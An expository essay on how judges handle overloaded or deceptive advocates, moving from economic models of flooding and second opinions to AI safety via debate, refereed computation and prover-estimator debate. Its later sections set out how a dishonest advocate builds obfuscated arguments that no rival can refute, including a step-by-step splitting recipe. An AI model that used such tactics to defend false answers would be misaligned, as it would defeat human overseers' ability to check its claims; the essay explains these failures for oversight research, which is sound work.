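Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, studies a single sender who reports bad news exactly but lumps all sufficiently good news into one message. This sender reveals more when attending to the message takes the receiver a little effort than when it takes none, because the message has to be informative enough for the receiver to bother with it.

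These results don't carry over to flooding, however. In Jain and Whitmeyer's model, the doctor's effort depends only on what the doctor reads, not on what the companies publish, so a company can't hide a side effect by adding 300 pages around it. The doctor can always find a shorter version that is accurate in what it covers. A judge facing 200 claims has no such version, and each claim the accountant adds makes the important one harder to find.

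### Overload without a plan

A judge can end up in the same position even if nobody means to hide anything. Suppose a city must choose which flood defences to build, and its planning judge will hear two of the experts who submit proposals. Four experts have good proposals, and any number have mediocre ones. Experts must pay a fee to submit a proposal. An expert with a good proposal is willing to pay a higher fee because a hearing is more likely to go well.

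If the fee is high enough, only the four good experts apply, and the judge can pick any two of them without reading their summaries. If the fee falls and 36 mediocre experts also apply, a judge who reads summaries in random order has to read about eight to find the first good expert. With 396 mediocre experts, the judge has to read about 80. At five minutes per summary, the search takes about 40 minutes with 40 applicants and nearly seven hours with 400. At some point the judge gives up and picks two applicants at random, and with 400 applicants, both are mediocre 98% of the time.

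Lowering the fee helps if it was so high that nobody applied, because good experts then enter. The harm begins when mediocre experts start to apply. Each of them has a sensible reason to apply, and none of them is hurt by making the other experts harder to find. If experts have to invest in good proposals, overload also weakens their reason to invest, because a judge who picks at random doesn't reward quality.

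More competition therefore makes matters worse when each expert is promoting a separate proposal and can only add more material. In a dispute over a single question, the parties have opposing interests in what the judge reads. If the judge already leans towards the claimant, further reading can only hurt the claimant, who therefore benefits from anything that distracts the judge. The defendant wants the judge to read whatever might change the decision. This helps the judge if the defendant can point to a particular page, but helps little if the defendant can only file more pages.

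Forcing the claimant to disclose doesn't solve this problem. In the original fire case, the claimant's accountant left out the $15,000 that the shop received for its damaged goods. If a new rule required the accountant to include it, the accountant could comply by putting the sale on page 70 of a 111-page schedule. (The Pew Health Group found that 111 pages was the median length of disclosure statements for basic accounts at the ten largest US banks.) Even with no rival expert, the accountant could give the judge too much to read while following a rule meant to help the judge.

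A requirement to write plainly also has a limit, because the accountant may be able to change the facts being described. If the shop sells the damaged goods in 300 lots of $50, each line of the schedule can be short and clear. A judge who reads ten lines finds $500, which isn't enough to change the award.

### Why a second opinion can hurt

*The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, by Thordal-Le Quement, shows that when a judge hears experts one at a time, the freedom to keep going can do harm because it changes what the experts say. Hearing them this way seems to offer some protection from overload, since the judge can stop whenever the answer is clear.

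The simplest example has three equally likely states, which we can take to be losses of $0, $50,000 and $100,000. Every accountant knows the loss. Some are honest and want the award to match it, and the others want the award as high as possible. The judge can't tell which are which, and an accountant doesn't know whether the judge has already consulted someone else. The accountants can lie, and the judge can't recognise a false report by reading it.

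If the judge can consult only one accountant, an honest accountant reports the exact loss and a biased one always reports $100,000. The judge believes reports of $0 and $50,000 but treats a report of $100,000 with some suspicion. If 95% of accountants are honest, the judge awards about $93,000 after a report of $100,000.

Now suppose the judge can ask for a second opinion at no cost. The judge does so only after hearing $100,000, since only that report might come from a biased accountant. If nothing burned, a biased accountant who says $100,000 triggers a second consultation, which will probably turn up an honest accountant and lead to an award of $0. Saying $50,000 is safer, because it sounds honest and the judge won't ask anyone else. But if biased accountants say $50,000, the judge can no longer assume that report is accurate. Thordal-Le Quement shows that exact reporting can't be sustained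 when at least half of the accountants are honest.

A cruder report does survive, in which honest accountants say only whether there was a loss. After two reports of a loss, the judge awards about $75,000, whether the true loss was $50,000 or $100,000. The following figures, calculated from the example's formulas, show the judge's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) at two levels of honesty.

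| Share of accountants who are honest | Judge can ask only once | Judge can ask again for free |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $24,900 | $22,100 |
| 95% | $13,800 | $20,500 |

The second opinion helps when one in five accountants is biased, because catching the biased ones is worth the loss of detail. When only one in 20 is biased, the judge gives up a lot of detail to catch very few people. The judge would then do better to ask only once, but can't credibly promise to, because after hearing $100,000 the judge will always be tempted by a free second opinion.

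Thordal-Le Quement proves similar results for a loss that can take any value in a range. If experts are trustworthy enough and consultation is cheap enough, a judge does better with one expert available than with two. Raising the price of a consultation can also help the judge. If a second opinion costs slightly more than it is worth, the judge won't ask for it, and the first expert can report in detail.

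A larger share of honest experts can also hurt the judge by making reports less detailed. When the judge is free to ask a second expert, honest experts can use at most 2/β grades in their reports, where β is the share of experts who are honest. At 66% they can report the loss as low, medium or high, but at 67% they can use only two grades. This is because a biased expert is now slightly more likely to be followed by an honest one, and so has slightly more reason to fake a moderate report.

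These judges draw the correct conclusions from everything they hear. The trouble arises because the experts anticipate what the judge will do next. The biased experts all lean the same way, so the curses apply more to consulting one side repeatedly than to hearing rival sides. Thordal-Le Quement contrasts them with Li's 2010 study of experts whose hidden biases may point in either direction, where hearing two experts was always better than hearing one. A judge in the fire case therefore has more reason to worry about consulting a second accountant for the claimant than about consulting the defendant's accountant.

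### What limits save and what they cut off

The usual remedy for a judge with too little time is to restrict the advocates. Courts set page limits, and developers who train AI debaters can set word limits. Such a cap works well against flooding. If the claimant's accountant may file only ten claims, the judge can read them all, and the chance of reading a decisive false claim rises from 5% to 100%. The accountant may respond by packing 20 assertions into each claim, so the cap has to cover length as well as number.

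A cap of ten claims prevents one kind of concealment but allows another, and it hurts whoever needs more than ten claims to make a true case. In the example of the five inspection reports, an owner with three good reports could prove the case by showing all three. If the judge can read only two, errors are unavoidable when the parties can do nothing except show reports that help them. The problem is worse with the 300 sales of damaged goods. If the defendant's accountant may show only ten sales, the judge sees $500 of the $15,000.

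A cap also leaves the advocates to choose which claims the judge reads. Milgrom's salesman could show only the k best pieces of data, and he didn't deceive a buyer who reasoned correctly about the rest. But a judge who takes the ten claims as typical of the other 190 would be misled, even after reading every permitted word.

Charging advocates for the judge's time keeps mediocre experts from applying to the flood-defence hearing, as long as experts with good proposals expect to gain more and can afford to pay. If the good experts are poor and the mediocre ones work for rich companies, the fee keeps out the good experts instead.

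Limiting the number of consultations also has mixed results. In the example with three possible losses, a binding limit of one opinion cuts the typical error from $20,500 to $13,800 when 95% of accountants are honest, but raises it from $22,100 to $24,900 when 80% are. A court would need a fairly good estimate of how many experts are biased to know whether to adopt the limit. It would also have to enforce the limit, because the benefit disappears if experts suspect that the judge will make an exception.

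The order of speaking matters even if the judge reads no more than before. With one inspection report from each side, the judge made three errors when the sides took turns and five when they filed simultaneously. An insurer who has seen the owner's report can choose the most relevant answer, and the judge can learn something if the insurer fails to give one. But strict turn-taking isn't enough if the judge only counts the reports.

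A better approach may be to limit what the judge has to check and let the advocates assert more. Glazer and Rubinstein mention such a procedure, but set it aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments. In it, the owner names three days on which it claims the reports were favourable, without showing the reports. The insurer wins if it can produce an unfavourable report for one of those days, and otherwise loses.

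This procedure makes no errors. An owner with three good reports lists those days, and the insurer has no bad report from them to produce. An owner with fewer must list at least one bad day, and the insurer knows which it is and can produce that report. The judge reads at most one report, half as many as under the rules that made three, four or five errors. Unlike those rules, this procedure lets the owner make claims that may be false. This is safe only because the insurer knows all five reports and the judge can recognise a bad one on sight.

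## Can a judge settle a dispute over an argument too long to check?

A judge could decide correctly after reading one of the five inspection reports, because the insurer knew which one mattered. The same approach works for much longer arguments.

Suppose the award in a fire case is the sum of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time for only one addition. The claimant's accountant files a schedule in which each line gives one invoice's amount and the running total, and the last total is the claimed loss, $75,000. The defendant's accountant then names one line. The judge adds that line's invoice to the total on the line above, and rejects the claim if the result differs from the total on the named line. Otherwise, the judge accepts the claim.

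Suppose the invoices actually add up to $60,000. The running total starts correctly at zero but ends at the wrong figure, $75,000, so one line must contain the first wrong total. The total just above it is correct, so the claimant's accountant must have added wrongly on that line, and the defendant's accountant wins by identifying it. If the claimant's accountant had added correctly throughout, every line would have passed the check and no objection could have succeeded.

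The defendant's accountant has to name the line that contains the error. If line 700 adds the extra $15,000, every later total is also $15,000 too high, but line 900 still correctly adds its invoice to the wrong total above it. An objection to line 900 would fail, and the judge would accept a false claim. Here the right line is easy to find, because the defendant's accountant can add up the invoices and see where the two sets of totals first differ.

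After rejecting the $75,000 figure, the judge still doesn't know what the loss was. If the defendant's accountant says it was $20,000, that figure needs its own schedule, which the claimant's accountant can attack. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) uses two such stages of claim and attack, one for each advocate, to settle sums with an enormous number of terms.

### Sums that nobody could write out

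Some sums are too long even for the advocates to write down. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024, of which 97 are below 512 and 75 are above it. Suppose an advocate claims that there are 173. The judge asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to 173, so at least one of them is false. If the advocate says 97 and 76, the rival disputes the upper count, and the advocate has to split the 76 in the same way. After ten halvings, the advocate is left defending a claim about a single number, such as "1,023 is prime". The judge can settle the dispute by dividing 1,023 by 3.

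Doubling the range adds only one round. For all the numbers with up to 60 binary digits, about a billion billion, the judge needs 60 rounds of simple addition and one check of a single number. Halving also works for a long simulation if it involves no chance. One advocate states what the simulated system looks like at the midpoint and at the end, the rival says which half contains an error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step.

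### What debate can decide in principle

Irving, Christiano and Amodei wanted a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for human supervisors to judge directly. Their main theoretical result is that a polynomial-time judge can decide every question in PSPACE if both advocates argue as well as possible.

"Polynomial-time" means that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Even a small memory can allow an extremely long computation. A counter with 100 binary digits fits on one line of paper, but counting through all its values takes more than 10³⁰ steps.

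To see where the result comes from, write q for the question, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the statements the advocates make in turn, and H for the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning yes. The advocate who argues for "yes" can force a win if

there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

With only x₀, the formula describes a judge who hears one advocate and can check a solution but couldn't have found it. With x₀ and x₁, the rival can point out a flaw in the solution, and with x₂ the first advocate can point out a flaw in that objection. Complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE question as a formula of this kind with a polynomial number of turns. The advocate for "yes" chooses the statements after "there is" and the rival chooses those after "for every", so the advocate for "yes" has a winning strategy exactly when the true answer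 is yes.

The mathematics is older than its use in AI. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, credits Chandra and colleagues with proving that two advocates with unlimited computing power, arguing before a polynomial-time referee, can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, which are those a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory. Feige and Kilian later studied a version in which the referee can question the advocates in private. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, the advocates can settle every question that a computer can answer in exponential time if the referee can question them over many turns. If each advocate gets only one turn and they answer at the same time, they can again settle exactly the questions in PSPACE.

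A game of Go with a limit on the number of moves illustrates both the appeal of the result and its main weakness. A novice can find out whether the first player can force a win by letting two perfect players finish the game and counting the score. But if the players are very good rather than perfect, the score is only evidence about who played better. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. Their proposal relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

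### Why one advocate isn't enough

A theorem from the early 1990s raises a puzzle by showing that a polynomial-time judge can also decide every problem in PSPACE if it asks a single untrusted advocate the right questions, with no rival present. The judge needs some random choices and must accept a tiny risk of error.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why this doesn't solve the problem of supervising AI. The single-advocate methods work only if every step of the computation can be written in exact mathematical form. A step such as "decide whether this clause of the contract is fair" can't be written that way. The judge can ask a person and get an answer, but can't inspect the process that produced it. Computer scientists call a source of answers like this an oracle. The PSPACE result for debate still holds when the computation uses an oracle, but the result for a single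 advocate doesn't.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-advocate method can work for all computations that use an oracle. If the conclusion depends on a million of the oracle's answers all being right, a judge with nobody to point out a false one has to check nearly all of them.

An exception is a conclusion that would still hold if a few answers were wrong. Suppose at least 1% of the answers would have to be false to change it. If the conclusion is wrong, a judge who checks 300 answers at random will find a false one about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues use this idea in full procedures in which the judge needs only one advocate. They see this as an advantage because debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of which has to be truthful.

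### How little the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read the whole debate, which could be very long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of it the judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still let the honest advocate force the right verdict. The count includes bits read from the question's own data and from the advocates' statements, but not anything the judge leaves unread.

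Their upper bound uses the same challenge as the schedule of invoices. They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The judge and both advocates know how the gates are connected. One advocate says the circuit's final output is 0 and writes down the output of every gate. The rival says it is 1 and replies with the number of one gate whose stated output doesn't follow from its inputs.

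The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates. The judge then reads the gate's stated output and its two inputs, which takes three more bits, and checks whether they fit together. The total is at most

log₂(size) + 3.

If the true output is 0, an honest advocate fills in every gate correctly and leaves the rival nothing to attack. If it is 1, an advocate who writes 0 for the final gate must have made a false step somewhere. (An advocate who writes 1 there has conceded, and the rival wins by pointing to the final gate.)

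For a circuit with 1,024 gates, the judge therefore reads at most 10 + 3 = 13 bits, and for one with about a million gates, at most 23. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit to this limit. Only three of the bits concern the computation itself, and the rest are for finding the right place in the circuit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply this procedure to the judge. Suppose a judge would normally read a long debate and spend a day working out who won. The judge's reasoning is also a computation, so one advocate can write out every step of it and the other can point to a step that fails. If the question is a million bits long and the judge's reasoning would take the cube of that number of gates, or 10¹⁸, the judge now reads at most 63 bits. In general, for a question of length n, O(log n) bits (at most a constant times log n) are enough to decide everything that debate with a polynomial-time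 judge can decide.

The judge can't do much better. After reading each bit, the judge has at most two choices of where to read next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits could look in fewer than 2^ℓ places overall. If each of a million bits of data could change the answer, the judge must read at least 20 of them. Choosing places at random saves at most about three bits if the judge may be wrong up to a third of the time. Feigenbaum describes an earlier result in which a referee who tosses coins reads only a constant number of bits of the debate, but that count excludes the question, which the referee can read freely.

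Twenty-three bits is less than three letters of ordinary text, and no human judge could work with so little. The result assumes all-powerful advocates and a judge who knows the circuit. It is useful in practice because the judge's burden grows slowly with the length of the argument, if the judge can understand each step.

### Referees for hired computers

A version of this procedure was implemented before anyone proposed it for AI debate. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) considered a client with a small computer who pays several companies to run a large program and gets different answers. They showed how the client can find the right answer as long as at least one company is honest, and they built a working prototype for Windows programs.

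The companies started from the same program and the same data, so there must be a first step after which their machines were in different states. The client asks each company for a fingerprint of its machine's state halfway through. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the contents of the memory. If the fingerprints match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise it began in the first. The client repeats this within the half where the disagreement began until one step is left, which takes about 30 rounds for a program with a billion steps. The client then runs that step and sees who was wrong. Finding a second state with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so a company can't later claim that its machine was in a different state from the one it fingerprinted.

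*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training neural networks. The referee finds the training step at which two companies' results diverged, then the single operation within that step responsible for the difference, such as a matrix multiplication. Redoing that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The whole arrangement, including paying both companies, costs less than ten times as much as running the program once, while a cryptographic proof that needs no second company costs at least 10,000 times as much.

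This method works only if two honest companies always get exactly the same result. Computers round off decimals, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues had to write software that always adds in the same order, which made a small language model about 60% slower to train and run. If every company is dishonest, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's wrong answer.

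### Two demands on the people involved

The judge can settle the dispute only if the honest advocate can find the bad step and the judge is never wrong about a small step. Asking several people can correct occasional slips, but not an error that most people make, so *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats such shared errors as a separate problem.

Finding the bad step was easy in the schedule of invoices, but it can be practically impossible for other questions in PSPACE. The best prime-counting method that Irving and colleagues mention takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers with up to n binary digits. A laptop can manage the billion or so steps needed for 60 digits, but no computer can manage the roughly 10⁶⁰ needed for 400. An advocate could then make up a count, and although the judge's part would still be easy, the rival would have no way to tell which half of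 the range was wrong.

*Refereed Learning* shows the same difficulty in a more practical setting. A researcher wants to know which of two AI models better predicts how proteins interact, and each laboratory test is expensive. With two competing advocates, the researcher needs only a single test to choose a model whose error is almost as low as the better one's, whereas with one advocate the researcher would have to test almost every possible case. But in general the advocates' work doubles with each extra bit in the description of a protein, and Canetti, Linder and Wagaman prove that no procedure with this guarantee can avoid such growth for every pair of models.

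### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the procedure to be efficient for the honest advocate as well as the judge. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest advocate should need only about T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions put to human judges should stay fixed as T grows.

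One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher plans to find the studies, exclude those with clear flaws, and combine the results. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement, and there may be thousands of such decisions. One AI carries out the plan and writes down every step, including its prediction of what a person would say at each decision. The other AI points to one step that it says is wrong, and a person judges only that step.

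The honest rival can find the bad step by carrying out the plan itself and comparing the steps. This takes about as much work as the review did. More computing power doesn't help the dishonest side, because every false conclusion still needs a false step. The first demand is met for any plan that both AIs can carry out in full.

In the simplest version, the judge has to handle snapshots of the computation's memory, which can be large, as in the halving of a simulation. Cross-examination removes this need. The judge and the advocates can question separate copies of the same AI that can't communicate with one another, and the judge can look up a single step without reading the rest.

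People don't always agree about whether a study is flawed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for uncertain judgements. The AI now predicts a probability, say a 75% chance that a person would find the study flawed. The two AIs then jointly generate a random number to decide whether the study counts as flawed, so neither can choose the outcome. If the rival AI objects to the 75%, a panel of people judges the study, and the AI that made the prediction wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

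Small errors in a long argument can add up. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 judgements to come out "yes", and each "yes" is practically certain. If an advocate understates each probability as 99.9%, no single error is noticeable, but the chance that all 1,000 come out "yes" falls to about 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the final probability can change by at most K times the largest change in any single judgement's probability. In this example, K would have to be above 600.

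The number of human judgements the procedure needs grows with K². It saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T, so for a million-step argument K must be well below 1,000. Even with K = 1, the published procedure requires the panel's share to be within about 0.17 percentage points of the prediction, and its formula gives about 20 million judgements. The version without uncertainty needs only one. The proof uses generous constants, and a real system could probably manage with fewer than 20 million, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a practical number.

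The guarantee also covers problems where an AI has to propose a plan and justify it step by step. The rival then attacks a step of the plan or the justification. But the theorem assumes that the honest advocate already has a good plan and a justification that people could check, and it doesn't cover how hard these are to find.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes doubly-efficient debate as a method for a narrower class of problems than the original proposal. These are problems where the AIs can write out the whole argument and a person with enough time could check it. A contract of 10,000 clauses might qualify, if each clause can be judged alongside a few others.

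However, an AI may reach its answers by shortcuts that no person can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper, considers what happens when the AI has to expand each of its steps into many steps that people can judge. If an argument has 10,000 steps and each expands into another 10,000, the full version has 100 million, which may be more than the AI can produce.

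If the AI expands only the step that the rival disputes, it writes 20,000 steps instead of 100 million, and a person still judges just one. But this brings back the first demand in a harder form, because the rival must choose a step before anyone has expanded it. A rival who knows that one of the 10,000 steps is false, but not which one, may have to expand them all.

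## What if the honest expert cannot find the flaw?

An advocate can be sure that an argument is wrong without knowing which step to attack. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this was the one problem they couldn't fix in debates they organised between people to test ideas for AI debate. They call it the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument supports a false answer and contains an error that neither advocate can efficiently locate, even if both know it's there.

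### Debates about icebergs

The debates were about physics problems that the judges couldn't solve alone. Barnes and Christiano accepted only judges who got all five questions right on a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. One of the problems was what happens to the water level when floating icebergs containing different things melt.

At first, dishonest advocates used simpler tricks. Barnes told the podcast AXRP (2021) about one who used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one part of the argument, and the ice plus an air bubble in another. A judge who saw one part at a time couldn't notice the switch. Cross-examination dealt with this by letting the rival ask what "the iceberg" meant in a given statement. The advocate's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement, had to answer without knowing which meaning would later help.

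Other dishonest advocates steered the debate away from their weak points or round in circles. Barnes and Christiano therefore made advocates give up a small part of their score to choose what to argue about next. An honest advocate who knew where the error was would win those points back on reaching it, while a dishonest advocate attacking a sound argument would keep losing points without winning them back.

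That rule doesn't help an honest advocate who can't tell where the error is. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. At each early branch, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and the only obvious way to find it was to check every step.

Their recipe starts with a sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong. The sub-claim should also sound like something an honest advocate would say. You then claim that it is true and that it implies your answer. If the rival disputes either claim, you defend it in the same way.

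A version in formal logic shows why this works. Suppose the claimant's accountant wants the judge to believe that the fire destroyed more than $70,000 of stock. Both accountants know from the shop's bank records that this is false, but neither knows whether a delivery van arrived before the fire. The claimant's accountant makes two claims:

- The van arrived before the fire.
- If the van arrived before the fire, the loss was more than $70,000.

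Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if the van arrived, only the second claim is false, and if it didn't, only the first is. The defendant's accountant can't tell which claim is false.

Whichever claim the rival disputes, the accountant can split it again using another fact that nobody knows. Two rounds of splitting give four possible claims, and ten rounds give 1,024, with only one false claim in each case. The accountant has to write out only the two claims that come from the disputed one in each round. A rival who guesses which claims to dispute over ten rounds has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

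### What the judge sees

Suppose the judge checks ten of the 1,024 claims, chosen at random. All ten will hold if the argument is sound, but they will also all hold 99% of the time if it is the obfuscated one.

Listening to the advocates doesn't help either. The honest advocate says that the obfuscated argument must contain an error but can't point to it, and a dishonest advocate can say the same about a sound argument of the same length. A judge who follows either dispute to the end reaches one small claim that one side calls certain and the other calls 99.9% likely.

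In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the widest disagreement over any basic claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. Human judges can't reliably distinguish figures that close. To side with the honest advocate, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

A judge who trusted any argument the rival couldn't refute would accept whatever a skilled dishonest advocate chose to defend, because the recipe works for almost any false answer.

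The opposite response is to distrust long arguments in which every claim has to be right. A judge who did this would reject the obfuscated arguments, but honest arguments often have the same structure. The honest argument just mentioned already had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. Experts tend to reach an answer using concepts and experience that the judge lacks, and their arguments get much longer when they can't rely on these. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer much more often than they can write an argument that would make a lay judge equally confident in a reasonable time.

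A more careful judge might ask whether the critic would have found an error if there had been one. This sometimes works, but not always. Suppose somebody multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and asks the advocates whether the result has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest advocate runs a standard test that shows it does, without revealing them, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest advocate claims that there is no such factor below some number X and none above it. The honest advocate can't say which half of this claim is false, because knowing that would help to find the factors, and nobody knows how to find them quickly on an ordinary computer.

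Each advocate now says that the other's argument contains an error they can't find. But the honest advocate can explain that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than 300-digit factors. The dishonest advocate's failure to find an error in the proof is therefore evidence that the proof is sound, while the honest advocate's failure to find a factor is very weak evidence for the dishonest argument.

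In most subjects the judge has no such explanation. Barnes said on AXRP that an argument about mechanics might look fishy to her because it avoided a simpler approach, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. Most lay judges are in that position most of the time. An expert who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that an argument takes the wrong approach, but it's hard to justify that sense step by step to someone who hasn't.

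Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges may be able to trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. Such an argument has to be either short or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong. Two later procedures rely on robustness.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a procedure in which the rival no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, argues for an answer and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true.

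1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These figures imply a new probability for the original claim. The prover gains if it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
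5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. At the bottom, a person judges a single small claim, and that verdict takes the place of the new probability.

Write p for the estimator's earlier probability and p′ for the new one. Let s be +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The prover's average payoff in a round is

stake × s × (p′ − p),

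and the estimator's is the same amount with the opposite sign. The stake is 1 in the final round and smaller in the earlier ones, growing by a fixed factor ρ from each round to the next. The prover also gets a very small opening payment, which is larger on average if the estimator thinks the prover's answer is likely.

Suppose the prover defends a false claim by splitting it into ten sub-claims that must all be true. One is false, but neither side knows which. In an ordinary debate, the rival would have to guess which one. Here, the estimator can give the whole claim a 0% probability and say that exactly one sub-claim is false, with each equally likely to be the one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them.

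The prover then has to pick a sub-claim and say whether the 90% is too high or too low. Suppose the prover says "too low" and a person judges the sub-claim. Nine times out of ten it is true and the prover gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is zero, and saying "too high" does no better. The prover could profit only by knowing where the error was, which by assumption it doesn't.

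*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares the estimator to a programmer reviewing a colleague's code. It's hard to find a bug by reading, but the reviewer can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the code fails in a way neither programmer can identify, the reviewer can still give it a low probability of working, and the colleague can't show that this estimate is unreasonable.

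### Why the prover needs a stable argument

A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and the estimator gives the same figures as before. The 0% for the whole claim is wrong by 100 percentage points, but the 90% for each sub-claim is wrong by only 10. If the prover splits one sub-claim into ten more, the estimator can spread the error again and be wrong by only one point on each, so the prover earns almost nothing despite being right throughout.

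An honest prover therefore needs an argument in which the estimator can't spread the error so thinly. Suppose everyone agrees that a drug works if most published studies are sound and support it, and suppose two thirds of them are sound and supportive. An estimator who insists that the drug doesn't work must claim that at least a quarter of those studies, or a sixth of the total, are unsound or unsupportive. So at least one of them must get a probability that is at least 25 points too low, and the prover picks that study. The error shrinks by a factor of four at most, so raising the stakes fourfold makes up for it.

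Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of having the wrong answer,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

The majority of two thirds has ρ = 4, and a claim that is true only if ten things are true has ρ = 10. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects both the definition and the theorem.

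The theorem has two halves. The first concerns an honest prover who can answer every sub-claim correctly and has a ρ-stable decomposition with d levels. On average, this prover earns at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator, however powerful. The second half says that for any prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computing power, that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

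(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. If η is small enough, a prover who lies often earns less than one who doesn't.

The second half doesn't need stability. A prover with an unstable argument loses out on average whether the argument is right or wrong. The people running the debate are therefore safe from obfuscated arguments even if they don't know which arguments are stable. However, they will also reject some true answers.

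With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only 1/256, so η has to be well below that. The estimator's size in the theorem also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and would have 90 digits for 99, so the prover can't simply list 99 studies in one step.

Someone would also have to find the right estimator. The theorem guarantees that a good one exists for each prover, but its winning probabilities may depend on how that prover behaves. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting these probabilities towards the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. Training would have to find an equally good estimator without them. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so a judge can't use it to determine who won a particular debate.

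The two systems must also know much the same things. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's article, Irving says that the prover shouldn't be able to hide things if the two are similar and the estimator can see the prover's thoughts or context. This no longer holds if the prover is stronger or very different. The estimator's 90% would be a poor estimate if the prover knew which of the ten sub-claims was false and could avoid it.

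Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small language models as a prover and an estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, with no clear upward trend, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou think that the incentives in the theory don't carry over to the way such models learn. They may be right, but their models had at most 8 billion parameters and struggled to write a coherent decomposition. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts rather than to win the game. The experiment didn't get far enough to test obfuscated arguments.

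### A rule against delicate arguments

Li and colleagues describe a simpler procedure for the same class of problems. The prover again splits a claim into sub-claims, and now says which of them are true. If the rival shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the rival picks a sub-claim at random, and the prover has to defend it in the same way. At the end, a person checks one small claim, and the prover wins if it was right about it.

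Suppose the prover claims that most of 99 papers support some statistical method, and cites 66 as supporting it. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the method, so the prover has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A rival who knows nothing about the papers can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a false claim, which is slightly more than one in four. In general, if a prover cites two thirds of the papers for a majority that doesn't exist, at least a sixth of all the papers are misreported, so the chance that a randomly chosen citation is false is at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

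If the prover says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the method, one misreported paper is enough to make the conclusion false. A random check would find that paper only one time in 50. Under the new rule, the rival can win without looking for an error, by pointing out that a single one could make the conclusion false. The prover then loses even if all 50 papers do support the method.

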